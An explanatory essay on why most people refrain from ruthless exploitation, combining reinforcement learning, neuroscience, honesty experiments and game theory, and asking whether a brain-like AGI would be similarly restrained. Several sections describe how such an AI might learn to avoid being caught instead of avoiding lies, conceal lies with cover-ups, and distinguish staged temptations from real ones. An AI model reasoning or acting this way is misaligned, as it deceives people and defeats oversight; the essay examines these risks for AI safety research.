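# Why most people are not ruthless, and whether a brain-like AI would be restrained for the same reasons

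## The puzzle: learning from reward, and people who mostly do not exploit each other

Most people usually pass up chances to lie, steal or take advantage of someone. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have long asked why, and the question now also matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Human brains learn partly from reward, and they plan by predicting what an action will lead to. Some researchers argue that a machine that learned and planned in the same way would lie and exploit people whenever it benefited from doing so. Yet most people, who seem to be agents of this general kind, do not behave that way. Either the argument is wrong somewhere, or something restrains people that might or might not restrain a machine.

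Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has done the most to frame the question this way. He thinks the human brain has inborn social motives, which a machine would lack unless its programmers found a way to build them in. Other explanations compete with his, and comparing them requires some machine learning vocabulary and a little neuroscience.

### Learning from reward

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their standard textbook, describe reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody tells the learner which action is correct, so it has to find out by trying things. One of their examples, a man called Phil making himself breakfast, is enough to introduce all the parts of reinforcement learning.

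Phil is hungry, so he eats a bowl of cereal, and it tastes good. The good taste is a reward. The reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what happens as good or bad, and so shapes the goals the system learns. Phil's might give 10 points for cereal on an empty stomach and 1 point on a full one. He did not choose these scores and cannot change them by deciding to.

Rewards tend to come late. Walking to a cupboard tastes of nothing, so a learner that looked only at immediate reward would never leave the chair. Most reinforcement learning systems therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of all the reward to expect from a given situation onwards. Later rewards usually count for less:

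V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is a number slightly below 1. A full bowl with a spoon beside it has high value before Phil has eaten anything.

In actor-critic learning, one component (the actor) picks actions and another (the critic) estimates value. The critic also checks its estimates against what happens next. The gap between the two is the reward prediction error:

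error = reward received + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old one

Suppose Phil's critic assigns a value of 8 to walking to the fridge for milk. He opens the door, finds no milk, and the value drops to 3. He has received no reward on the way, so with γ close to 1 the error is about 0 + 3 − 8 = −5. This negative error lowers the critic's estimate for next time and makes the actor less likely to walk to the fridge in the same circumstances. If the morning had gone exactly as the critic predicted, the error would have been zero and Phil would have learned nothing.

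Besides learning by trying, Phil knows that the corner shop sells milk, that it opens at seven, and that dry cereal is unpleasant. This knowledge is a model of the world, and he can use it to plan. He imagines either going to the shop or eating the cereal dry, compares the predicted result of each, and goes to the shop. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward and also learns a model of the world, which it uses to plan. After enough good breakfasts, the idea of cereal itself appeals to Phil. A desire is a learned concept that has come to seem good in itself because reward followed it.

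### A large learner and a small inborn teacher

There is good evidence that something like this happens in brains. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, who recorded from neurons in macaques that release the signalling chemical dopamine. Between 55 and 80% of those neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not react to a reward the animal fully expected. This matches the milk example. Later work tested whether the signal causes learning. A rat that already predicts food from one cue normally learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because there is no error left to learn from. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons at the right moment, the rats did learn about the second cue.

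Recent findings challenge the simple version of the theory, however. A mouse study, *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), found a second dopamine signal that strengthens the repetition of past actions whether or not they led to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Costa, Shimbo, Stalnaker and colleagues point to evidence that dopamine also tracks features of the world that carry no value, as one would expect if it helps an animal build a model. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the old framework a good deal or to drop it. We can safely say that brains learn partly from reward and use models, but not that they maximise a single number.

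In the third post of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which is the source of the reward function. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. It starts life producing useless output and becomes skilled through experience. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes lay down most of its circuitry. It runs reflexes and sends the learning subsystem signals about what is good and bad. Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, uses this division to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts while humans learn social deception. The learning machinery in the two species is built on much the same plan, he argues, but their steering subsystems train it differently.

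The sixth post of the series describes how the two parts would reach a decision together. The learning subsystem produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the shop". Learned predictors estimate many things about the thought at once, such as whether it will lead to something sweet, to pain, or to tears. The steering subsystem evaluates the thought by combining those predictions with what it senses directly, such as hunger. If the evaluation is good, the thought stays and starts to move the muscles; if it is bad, another thought replaces it ("actually, what about the café?"). On this account, rewards in the brain depend partly on what the person is thinking, whereas textbook reinforcement learning ties them to situations and actions.

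Byrnes presents all this as his own view, not the consensus of neuroscientists, and it has prominent opponents. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that the cortex contains inborn specialised modules, which would blur the line between learner and teacher. Chen and Macosko's *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) offers some support for Byrnes's view. In recent atlases of the mouse brain, the cortex and other learning regions consist of a fairly small set of repeated cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have by far the greatest variety. Chen and Macosko reason that a general-purpose learner can grow by copying, but every inborn rule needs its own circuitry. The atlas data are independent of Byrnes's work, but Chen and Macosko credit him with the idea behind their interpretation. Much of the variety may also serve reflexes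 like swallowing, so the atlases are better evidence for a large stock of inborn circuits than for a reward function in particular. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

The puzzle about ruthlessness depends only on people learning from some reward function and planning with some model. The brain's two-part anatomy matters more for working out what someone building a brain-like AI could copy and what they could leave out.

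### What "brain-like AGI" means

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people can. Brain-like AGI, which nobody has built, would use the brain's learning and planning principles, with whatever reward function its programmers write. The term excludes scans of a particular person's brain, neuron-by-neuron simulations, and today's large language models, which get much of their ability from imitating human text. Marblestone grants that if such models turn out to be enough for AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

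A brain-like AI would not necessarily have human motives. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, describes a slot in the source code where programmers can put any reward function they like. Some inborn drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for any system to become intelligent, and he expects AGI to have those. He thinks others, including the drives behind love, guilt and the sense of fairness, are unnecessary, partly because some very callous people are also very capable. A company could leave these out and reward the AI for increasing a bank balance instead.

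In his view, a learning algorithm does not make up the difference by itself. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would not start pursuing justice. The example shows that this kind of algorithm needs a reward function to develop goals. It leaves open how much decency an agent that lives among other people might learn from an ordinary, self-interested reward function, and several of the explanations of human restraint depend on that.

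### Consequentialist planning and ruthlessness

Consequentialist planning means choosing actions because of the future that the agent expects them to bring about. In its simplest form the agent considers each plan a, uses its model to estimate the probability P(o | a) of each outcome o, and picks the plan with the highest total

Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

where V(o) is how good the outcome o is by the agent's own lights. Phil does this, roughly, when he sets out for the shop. People also act for other reasons, such as habit or a promise, and Byrnes agrees that human preferences are a mixture.

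A ruthless consequentialist is an agent that pursues its goals by any means that work and gives no intrinsic weight to other people's welfare or to rules. Such an agent may still keep its promises for decades if doing so serves its goals. Its predictions P include how other people might help or hinder it, but its scores V give no intrinsic weight to their welfare.

Ruthlessness in this sense is easy to confuse with utilitarianism or with planning by consequences. Utilitarianism is an ethical theory on which the right act is the one that does most for everyone's welfare. A utilitarian may plan by consequences and even break rules, but is not ruthless, because they give other people's welfare full weight. Many people who reject utilitarianism also plan by consequences, for example when working out how to catch a train.

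Ruthlessness also differs from selfishness, because a ruthless agent's goal need not be about the agent. It could be to make a better solar cell. The goal can even involve other people. In one of Byrnes's examples, a machine that learned "it's good if the human is happy" goes on to drug the human by force. A cruel agent gives other people's welfare negative weight and will sacrifice something to see them suffer, whereas a ruthless agent gives their welfare no weight and would sacrifice nothing to hurt or spare them.

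Ruthlessness does not require competence. A swindler who misjudges a victim and goes to prison is still ruthless. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AGI can fall well short of perfectly coherent goal-seeking and still respond to incentives to gain power, provided that it can plan. Human irrationality therefore does not explain why most people are not ruthless, because irrational people could still be ruthless, but less effectively.

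### The argument for ruthlessness by default

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, sets out the case as a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and "sociopath" is his word for someone callous and without remorse.) Put as premises, the argument runs:

1. An AI that founds a company and runs it for years, or opens up a new science, has not picked its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds actions that work.
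2. In practice there are two explanations. The AI imitates people who can already do such things, or it has goals about the future and searches for actions that reach them.
3. Search of this kind uses any means available. It ranks plans by how well they reach the goal, and a plan does not fall in the ranking for being dishonest.
4. Rules that the AI learned through reward therefore turn into goals about results. "Lying is bad" becomes "getting caught lying is bad".

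It follows that an AI whose abilities do not come from imitation will be ruthless unless its builders deliberately try to prevent this and succeed.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The argument depends heavily on the second, and readers of the post immediately asked how anyone could know that there are only two answers. For the third, Byrnes appeals to the experience of people who built reinforcement learning agents before language models took over. Chen and Macosko mention a famous case in which a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly collecting power-ups, because this scored more than finishing the race. Cases like this show that a search will take a route its designers did not intend. But the game contained nobody to exploit, so the step from unintended routes to exploiting people rests more on the argument than on the cases.

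A trainer who penalises every lie she notices illustrates the mechanism in the fourth premise. She penalises only the lies she discovers, so "she found out" predicts a penalty better than "I said something false" does. A learner with a good model of the world can learn the better predictor, and once it plans with that predictor, a well-hidden lie looks fine to it. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, applies the same reasoning to a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever it follows the rules. He expects the robot to come to want its owner to notice it following the rules.

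Both examples involve a behaviourist reward function, one that depends only on outward actions and events, not on what the agent is thinking. Byrnes says that nearly all reward functions in the technical literature are behaviourist. Whether an agent would learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying depends on how it generalises from its experience. Critics dispute the premise that it would, as well as the second and third premises.

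### The human counterexample

These premises also apply to people. As a species, humans had nobody to imitate, yet the brain design they had in Pleistocene Africa went on to produce language, mathematics, the sciences, companies and a world economy. Byrnes attributes this to reinforcement learning and planning in the brain. His argument therefore implies that people would be ruthless unless something prevented it.

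He considers this a real question for his own side of the debate. He finds the usual replies wrong or too vague, including the claim that humans "just aren't smart and reflective enough" to be ruthless. But the counterexample can be interpreted in more than one way.

One possibility is that a premise is false. There may be other routes to great feats, or a rule learned through reward may be able to stay a rule. People may not even have one fixed objective. *Subjective functions* (2025) suggests that the ability to make up new objectives may be important to human-like intelligence. If a premise is false for people, it may also be false for a brain-like AGI, in which case the default would be milder than Byrnes thinks.

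Another possibility, and Byrnes's reading, is that all the premises are true but people also have social instincts that restrain them. Evolution gave people these instincts, and a careful programmer would have to do the same for a machine. If so, the decency of ordinary people is no reassurance about a machine without them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he still calls finding code that would produce good motives an unsolved problem.

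People might also be more ruthless than they look and behave well only because their circumstances reward it. One commenter on Byrnes's post wrote that most of history "looks suffused with ruthless sociopathy". Another replied that this would be good news, because it would mean that laws and norms restrain ruthless minds remarkably well and could perhaps do the same for AI. It matters which explanation is right because the same honest act can come from a motive that would last through any change of circumstances or from a calculation that could change with them.

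### One lie, in numbers

A small calculation separates the two. Suppose that honesty is worth 9 to an agent. A lie is worth 12 if nobody detects it and −20 if somebody does, which happens with probability p. The expected worth of lying is

12(1 − p) − 20p = 12 − 32p

and this is more than 9 when p is below 3/32, or about 9.4%. An agent that cares only about results will be honest at a 20% risk of detection and will lie at 5%.

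If the plan to lie itself carries a penalty of 5, whether or not anyone finds out, lying is worth 7 − 32p. Even with no risk, that is only 7, so honesty is worth more at every p.

| Chance of detection | Honesty | Lie, no added cost | Lie, with a cost of 5 on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| 5% | 9 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 9 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

Harsher punishment does not have the same effect. If the penalty for detection were 200 instead of 20, lying would still yield more than honesty whenever p was below 3/212, about 1.4%. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but never to zero. A capable planner can also reduce p. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the risk is 20%, and that a cover-up would lower the risk to 5% but subtract 1 from the reward. Lying and covering it up would then yield 10.4 − 1 = 9.4 on average, which is more than honesty yields, so the threat of punishment would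 lead the planner to conceal the lie.

The cost on the plan has limits too. It rules out this lie at every value of p because it is larger than 3, the most that the lie can gain over honesty. If the reward for an undetected lie rises from 12 to 15, lying is again the better choice when p is below 1/35, or about 2.9%. Only an unlimited cost would work as an absolute rule. An agent with a limited cost will still lie if the gain is large enough, which may also be true of many people.

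A behaviourist reward function has difficulty providing this kind of penalty, because it can penalise only lies that can be detected. The penalty has to depend on what the agent knows it is doing. If brain rewards depend partly on thoughts, people could have such a penalty.

### Five explanations and two questions

Five main factors might keep most people from living as ruthless consequentialists, and each would make a lie like the one above less likely.

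- Lack of opportunity. People seldom get a safe chance to exploit anyone, so p is rarely low enough.
- Dependence on others. People need the goodwill of those around them, which makes honesty worth more than 9 and detection worse than −20.
- Short planning horizons. A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent looks and how much weight it gives to distant outcomes. If people do not look far, many profitable schemes never enter the comparison.
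- Innate social drives. These are parts of the brain's reward function, set by genes, that respond to other people. They could put a cost on the plan itself.
- Internalised norms. An internalised norm is a social rule that a person follows because breaking it feels wrong, even when nobody would know. It too puts a cost on the plan, but the person learns from a particular society which plans carry the cost.

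We can ask of each explanation whether it accounts for how people actually behave, and whether it would also restrain a brain-like AGI. The answers can differ. For example, dependence on others might account for a large part of human honesty and still do nothing to restrain a machine that needed nobody's help.

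## Lack of opportunity: what people do when they cannot be caught

The simplest explanation of human restraint is that people are ruthless but rarely get the chance to gain much by wrongdoing at little risk. In the lying example, a ruthless agent lies only when the chance of detection, p, is below about 9.4%. If p is nearly always above such thresholds in real life, because colleagues talk to each other and relatives remember what they were told, a ruthless person will be honest nearly all the time.

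We can't tell from everyday honesty whether lack of opportunity explains why most people are not ruthless, because honesty looks the same whether a person had no chance to cheat or had one and declined it. Imagine two cashiers who have never stolen. One works under a camera, beside a manager who counts the till every hour, and may be ruthless for all we know. The other closes up alone each night in a shop whose owner never counts anything. That cashier has declined hundreds of chances to steal, and something other than risk must account for that.

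How many chances people have to cheat without being caught also depends on whether they look for them. A ruthless cashier under a camera would find out which corners it doesn't cover. If most people never look for such blind spots, we also need to explain why they don't.

### The Ring of Gyges

Plato illustrated this explanation with a story in book 2 of the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. Glaucon, one of the speakers, describes a shepherd in Lydia who finds a ring that lets him become invisible. The shepherd seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and one by an unjust man, and claims that both men would steal and kill as they pleased. On this view, people would most like to wrong others without being punished, and they most fear being wronged without being able to retaliate, so they accept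 laws as a compromise. Glaucon doesn't believe this himself, but he argues for it as strongly as he can so that Socrates will answer it.

If Glaucon's claim is right, we should expect nearly everyone to cheat when p is close to zero, including people of good reputation. We should also expect them to cheat as much as they can, since taking less is no safer when nobody can see what they take. A bigger prize should, if anything, lead more people to cheat.

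Socrates' answer takes up most of the rest of the *Republic*. He divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and holds that a person is just when reason governs the other two. He argues that wrongdoing strengthens the appetites until they take over, so a tyrant who gets away with everything ends up a slave to his desires. In book 10 he concludes that justice is good for the soul whether or not a person has the ring. This leaves open how many people would misuse the ring, since most of them might not see that doing so harmed them.

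### A die that nobody else sees

Experiments can test the claim about behaviour. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, gave students in Zurich a die at the end of an unrelated experiment. Each student rolled it in private and typed in the result of the first roll. A roll of 1 to 5 earned that many Swiss francs (about $0.80 each at the time), and a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged students to roll again to check that the die was fair, so they could not tell whether any individual had lied. They could still detect lying across the group, because honest reports of a fair die would divide about evenly, with 16.7% for each number.

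| Francs claimed | Share of 389 first-time participants | Share if all were honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 16.7% |

We can estimate from this how many students were honest. Presumably nobody lied to earn nothing, so the 6.4% who claimed zero were honest people who had rolled a 6. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so they made up about 6 × 6.4%, or 39%, of the group. Claims of five francs exceeded the one-sixth expected from honest reporting by about 18 percentage points. People who always claim five would roll a real 5 one time in six, so this excess includes only five-sixths of them. In total, they made up at most 22% of the group, which means Glaucon's prediction fits about one student in five. Roughly another 20% lied but claimed less than the maximum, usually four francs.

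Several variations of the experiment produced much the same pattern. In one, students took their winnings from an envelope of five coins, sealed the rest inside and dropped the envelope into a box by the door, so the experimenters could not tell who had claimed what. About 33% took all five coins, compared with 29% in a group whose envelopes the experimenters could trace. Tripling the payments did not increase the share who claimed the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also let 34 students choose a payment without rolling a die, so they had nothing to lie about. Of these, 85% took five francs and nobody took zero. Modesty evidently leads a few people to take less than the maximum, but it does not explain why some students admitted to rolling a 6, which paid nothing.

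Repetition had a larger effect. Among 111 students who came back for a second session, the share claiming four or five francs rose from 52% to 77%. The same arithmetic gives 27% honest people in the second session and up to 42% full liars. Some newcomers may not have trusted the anonymity. Others may have been honest only because lying didn't occur to them. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what other people had reported, 12 guessed that every outcome was reported equally often, as it would be if nobody lied. None of 19 experienced students guessed this.

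### Ninety experiments together

The Zurich students were less honest than average. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It put every result on a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The Zurich students claimed an average of 3.52 francs, or about 0.41 on this scale.

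We can't tell from an average like this how many people lied, because it would be about the same whether a quarter of people took everything or everyone took a quarter. But it is far from 1, the average we would expect if participants were ruthless. In contrast to the Zurich result, people who made the same report repeatedly, up to 50 times, tended to claim less. Behaviour changed little in the dozen or so studies where the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter.

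To find out why people hold back, Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, a computer made the random draw, so the researchers could see the true result but could not link it to a name. People exaggerated significantly less than when the true result stayed private. In another, participants drew from an urn with a high-paying and a low-paying result. When the researchers raised the proportion of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%, which made a high claim easier to believe, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. The only explanations tested that fit the results combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

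Glaucon was therefore partly right. Even when lying carries no punishment, people lie more if they can't be caught, because some of them care what a stranger thinks of them. But many people don't lie even when their reputation is safe.

### Lost wallets

Reporting a die roll is an odd task, and the participants know that they are in an experiment. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested people who did not know they were in one. Research assistants walked into banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 355 cities in 40 countries and handed an employee a wallet, saying that they had found it on the street and were in a hurry. They left no contact details and asked for no receipt. Each of the 17,303 wallets was a transparent card case with a key, a shopping list and business cards showing the owner's email address. Some also held $13.45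 in cash, adjusted for local prices. The researchers waited 100 days to see who wrote to the owner.

Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum, $94.15. Employees in those countries reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Glaucon would have predicted the reverse. The 299 people whom Cohn and colleagues asked to guess the US rates also expected reporting to fall as the money increased, from 73% to 55%. Academic economists expected it to stay roughly flat.

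Cohn and colleagues explain the result with two motives. One is concern for the owner. When they left the key, which is useless to anyone else, out of the wallet, reporting fell by 9.2 percentage points. The other is a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. In surveys, people rated keeping a wallet as more like stealing the more money it contained, while including a key made no reliable difference.

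In the lying example, a fixed penalty of 5 on the plan to lie no longer prevented the lie once the reward for an undetected lie rose from 12 to 15, because lying was then worth 10 and honesty only 9. If the penalty grows with the gain, say from 5 to 8, the larger lie is worth only 7 and honesty is still better. The wallet results suggest that human restraint can work like this, at least up to about $94.

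Critics have questioned what the emails measure. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China, where email rates had been low in the original, and also tried to recover the wallets. Email rates were similar, but the researchers recovered about 78% of the wallets, so many employees who never wrote had kept the wallet safe. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing. The wallets contained no money but had a code that opened the messaging app WeChat, and employees reported 59.3% of them. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the original Chinese figure of 7%, since the designs differed, but a missing email is clearly poor evidence of theft.

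The effect of money has held up better, though its cause is less certain. In *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"* (2023), Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, three of the original researchers, point out that the Chinese replication also found more emails for wallets with money. In the same data, cash was missing from about 10% of the recovered wallets that had held some, so a minority of people did take money. Conscience may not fully explain the extra emails. In an online experiment by Hung and colleagues, people were more likely to suspect a scam when the wallet was empty than when it held a large sum, so cash may increase reporting partly by making a scam seem less likely.

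### Small stakes, suspicion and habit

A ruthless agent would take even five free francs, so these small stakes are enough to show that most participants were not ruthless in the strict sense. They don't show that people would stay honest at any stakes, since those who decline a small bribe may accept a large one.

There is little evidence on how people behave when the stakes are high. After adjustment for local prices, the largest possible gain in the pooled die-rolling studies was $50, and the fullest wallets held less than $100. Abeler and colleagues found that an extra dollar changed the average on their 0-to-1 scale by between −0.005 and +0.003, depending on the method. They infer that larger payments are unlikely to make everyone lie fully, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. A rise of 0.003 per dollar, if it stayed linear, would bring the average to 1 within a few hundred dollars.

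Taxes involve larger sums. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi cite research in which people pay more tax than the risk of audits and fines would predict, while Cohn and colleagues cite estimates that evasion costs the United States hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Neither shows how much opportunity matters. Employees have little chance to hide their wages when employers report them directly to the tax office, so an honest return may reflect only that lack of opportunity.

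Participants may also suspect that somebody is watching. In the computer-drawn version of the reporting task, letting researchers know the true result changed what people reported, which is some evidence that people had not already assumed the researchers knew it. The wallet recipients had no reason to suspect an experiment, and neither security cameras nor the presence of other people explained the effect of money. However, they were at work, and the stranger had just chosen not to keep the wallet. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, suggests that the stranger's example may have prompted them to be honest too.

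People look less honest when sales are unattended. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe a field study by Pruckner and Sausgruber of newspapers sold from a box with a coin slot. More than 30% of customers paid something, but the average payment was a third of the price. Opportunity seems to matter a good deal here, perhaps because taking a newspaper feels less like stealing than keeping a stranger's cash does.

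The hardest objection to test is that people stay honest in the laboratory out of habit. Someone who has spent 20 years in a world that punishes lies may keep telling the truth during a ten-minute experiment. Honesty declined with experience on the second visits in Zurich, which fits this idea, but the pooled studies do not show the same decline. Even so, a habit that continues when there is no risk restrains the person from within, so lack of opportunity is not the only restraint. These experiments are too short to show how long such a habit would last. Rulers with unchecked power come closer to a long-term test because they can escape punishment for years, though even they need some people's help.

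### When the chance of detection falls

A brain-like AGI would tend to find more opportunities to act without being caught as its abilities grew, so lack of opportunity would restrain it less. A faster agent can search more situations for openings, and a more skilled one can predict what people will check and prepare a cover story. An agent with access to accounts and records can alter the evidence that would expose it.

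Suppose an agent gets 1,000 chances a year to tell the lie in the example, with the risk of detection spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If it cares only about results, it will lie in the 94 cases where the risk is below 9.4%. If it becomes good enough at concealment to halve every risk, it will tell 188 lies, and if it cuts every risk to a tenth, it will tell 938, although its motives have not changed. An agent that also subtracts 5 from the value of the plan itself would tell none of these lies at any level of skill.

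Developers could counter this for a time by recording everything a machine does and staging thousands of false temptations, which no shop owner could do to a cashier. As long as the machine cannot tell a staged temptation from a real one, it has to treat p as high. But a more capable agent would probably be better at telling them apart.

Byrnes worries that human honesty may depend on the chance of being caught never quite reaching zero. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that when he feels tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. The image comes to mind because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could find lies that had no plausible chance of being discovered, and then, on the pessimistic reading, nothing would stop it from telling them.

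He also gives a reason to doubt that he is mainly afraid of other people's reactions. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind it, yet he is comfortable annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he cares about being an honest person, and that a motive like this can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires it in the right way. This is one man's introspection, though it agrees with the finding that people want to be honest as well as to look honest. A ruthless agent that merely disliked risk would have no such motive, and Byrnes expects that it would behave well only until it had a good enough plan.

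## Dependence on other people: cooperation that pays

Getting caught deters people only if those who find out can do something about it, and usually they can. A colleague can refuse to help next time, a customer can go elsewhere, and a neighbour can take revenge. On this explanation, people behave well because they need other people's help in the future and fear their retaliation, even if they care about no one. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that we can learn to help someone we feel no kindness towards, because we expect help in return. He gave the example of two neighbours with corn to harvest.

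### When cooperation pays

Suppose that two farmers, Marta and Tom, each need help with the harvest every autumn. Each can either help the other or stay at home. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma, and they use four letters for what Marta can get out of it:

- T, the temptation, is what she gets if Tom helps her and she stays at home. Say this is 5.
- R, the reward for cooperating, is what she gets if both help. Say this is 3.
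- P, the punishment, is what she gets if neither helps. Say this is 1.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what she gets if she helps and Tom doesn't. Say this is 0.

If there were only one harvest, Marta would do better by staying at home whatever Tom did, since she would get 5 instead of 3 if he helped her and 1 instead of 0 if he didn't. Over many harvests, Tom can make his help depend on hers. Suppose he helps every year until she stays at home, and then never helps again.

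How much this threat matters to Marta depends on δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that she gives to next year compared with this year. It works like γ in the formula for value and reflects both her patience and the chance that she and Tom will still be neighbours. If she counts next year at 0.95 of this year but there is a 50% chance that Tom will move away, δ is 0.475.

If Marta always helps, she gets R every year:

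R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If she stays at home this year, she gets T once and P every year after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Setting the first total to be at least as large as the second, and multiplying both by 1 − δ, gives the condition for cooperation to pay:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what Marta gains this year by letting Tom down, 5 − 3 = 2. The bottom is the difference between her payoff from exploiting a willing partner and her payoff from having no partner, 5 − 1 = 4. She should therefore keep helping if δ is at least 2/4 = 0.5.

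Now suppose she buys a combine harvester and can bring in nearly the whole crop alone. Tom's help is still worth having, but P rises to 2.8. The threshold becomes 2/2.2, or about 0.91. The table compares her two options when δ is 0.9.

| What Marta gets without Tom (P) | Lowest δ at which helping pays | Total if she always helps | Total if she lets Tom down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 30 | 14 |
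| 2 | 0.67 | 30 | 23 |
| 2.8 | 0.91 | 30 | 30.2 |
| 3 | none below 1 | 30 | 32 |

Once P reaches 3, Marta does as well alone as she does with Tom, so she might as well take the 5, however patient she is. Her character is the same in every row. The harvester raises the threshold, while the threat of retaliation lowers it. If Tom would respond by damaging her crops every year, making P −5, the threshold would fall to 0.2.

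Cooperation can last when the condition holds, but it won't necessarily start. If Marta and Tom each expect the other to stay at home, neither gains by being the only one to help. The condition also assumes that Tom finds out when Marta has let him down, so it doesn't apply to an agent that could cheat without being detected.

### Reputation

Many dealings happen only once, but other people hear about them. Suppose a shopkeeper can gain 200 by cheating a tourist who will never come back. If the shopkeeper has 300 regular customers, and each has a 1% chance of hearing about it and taking away business worth 100, the expected loss is 300 × 0.01 × 100 = 300. Cheating would therefore leave the shopkeeper 100 worse off on average, even though the tourist can do nothing about it.

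The economic historian Avner Greif used this mechanism to explain how the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, could trust agents in distant ports with their goods. In his account, an agent who cheated one member of the group could expect no more work from any of them. Other historians, notably Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, argue that the traders also relied on courts, so it is unclear how far reputation alone kept agents honest.

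Reputation restrains cheats only if people can recognise them when they meet again. A seller who can open a new account under another name has less to lose by cheating. A good reputation can also help a ruthless person. Bernard Madoff's decades of standing on Wall Street helped him attract billions of dollars to a fraud. An agent that cares only about results will protect its reputation until it could gain more by betraying everyone who trusts it.

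### Giving to people who can't give anything back

If dependence were the whole explanation, decent behaviour should disappear when the other person can neither help nor retaliate. Economists test this with two games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Offers usually average about 40%. In the dictator game, the second player has to accept whatever the first decides. When the players are anonymous and play only once, the dictator has nothing to hope for or fear from the recipient.

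Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis combined more than 600 versions of the dictator game. Dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average. Around 36% of them gave nothing, 17% split the money equally, and 5% gave it all away. The average is lower than in the ultimatum game, which suggests that fear of rejection affects people, but most of the generosity remains without it.

People may do some of the remaining giving to look good to the experimenter. In the 1990s, when Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues made sure that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, giving fell by about half. The reporting experiments similarly found that people want to look honest as well as be honest.

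Another problem with the game is that some people who give in the standard version may just be avoiding the meanest option on offer. In an experiment by John List (2007), 71% of dictators gave something in the standard game, but only 10% did when they could also take up to $5 from the other player. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception. Engel had reported that letting dictators take money made no significant difference, but they found that it did.

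When both players in List's experiment had worked for their money, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took. Dependence can't explain why they didn't take a stranger's earnings, because the stranger could do nothing about it. List's other results look bad for human nature, since taking is closer to exploitation than failing to give is.

### People with power over others

Power makes a person less dependent on those beneath them. Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely implies that such a person will then become corrupt. This is difficult to test by observing people who already have power, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this problem by assigning people to be leaders.

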